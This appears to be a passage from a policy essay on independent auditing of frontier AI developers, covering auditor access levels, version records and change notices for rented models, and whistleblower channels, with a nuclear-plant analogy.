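Independent evaluators can reduce a company's control over its own test, but only if they have enough access. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they regard as the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. The top two levels aren't yet feasible, so for now even a good audit requires some trust. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that evaluators receive any information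 they ask for unless the developer gives them a specific reason for refusing. Developers could remove sensitive details from the published report, and the evaluators would say whether the missing details affected their conclusions.

A company that gives auditors access can still choose a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues therefore want standard terms that prevent this, and a separate body to check the auditors' work.

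For companies that rent a model, Facchini proposes that every answer carry a record of the version that produced it. The retailer's software could compare this record with the version the retailer tested in March and raise an alarm within a day of the April update. To reveal version drift too, the record would have to include the filters, numerical precision and system prompt. Because the provider would write the record, outsiders would still need to check occasionally that the model's behavior is consistent with it.

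Facchini also proposes a duty to announce changes, which would help most if notice came before the change and customers could try both versions. The retailer in the earlier example allowed its experts two weeks, so if notice came on the day of the update, it would run an untested assistant for two weeks. Facchini argues that a notice period can't count as evidence if it appears only in documentation that the provider can edit, which is a good reason to put the period in a contract.

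A company can still fail to report an event it knows about. Often only its staff can reveal this, because they know that the refund limit fell just before the test, or that four small updates were really one large one. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers, and requires the largest developers to give them an anonymous way to do so internally.

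Davis-Besse also had a programme for employees' concerns. Someone raised a concern about how thoroughly the plant had cleaned the lid in 2000, but the ombudsman apparently never processed it. In February 2001, a year before workers found the hole, the NRC reviewed whether staff felt free to raise safety problems and commented positively. A staff report would be harder to lose if it also went to an outside evaluator with the power to order a test.
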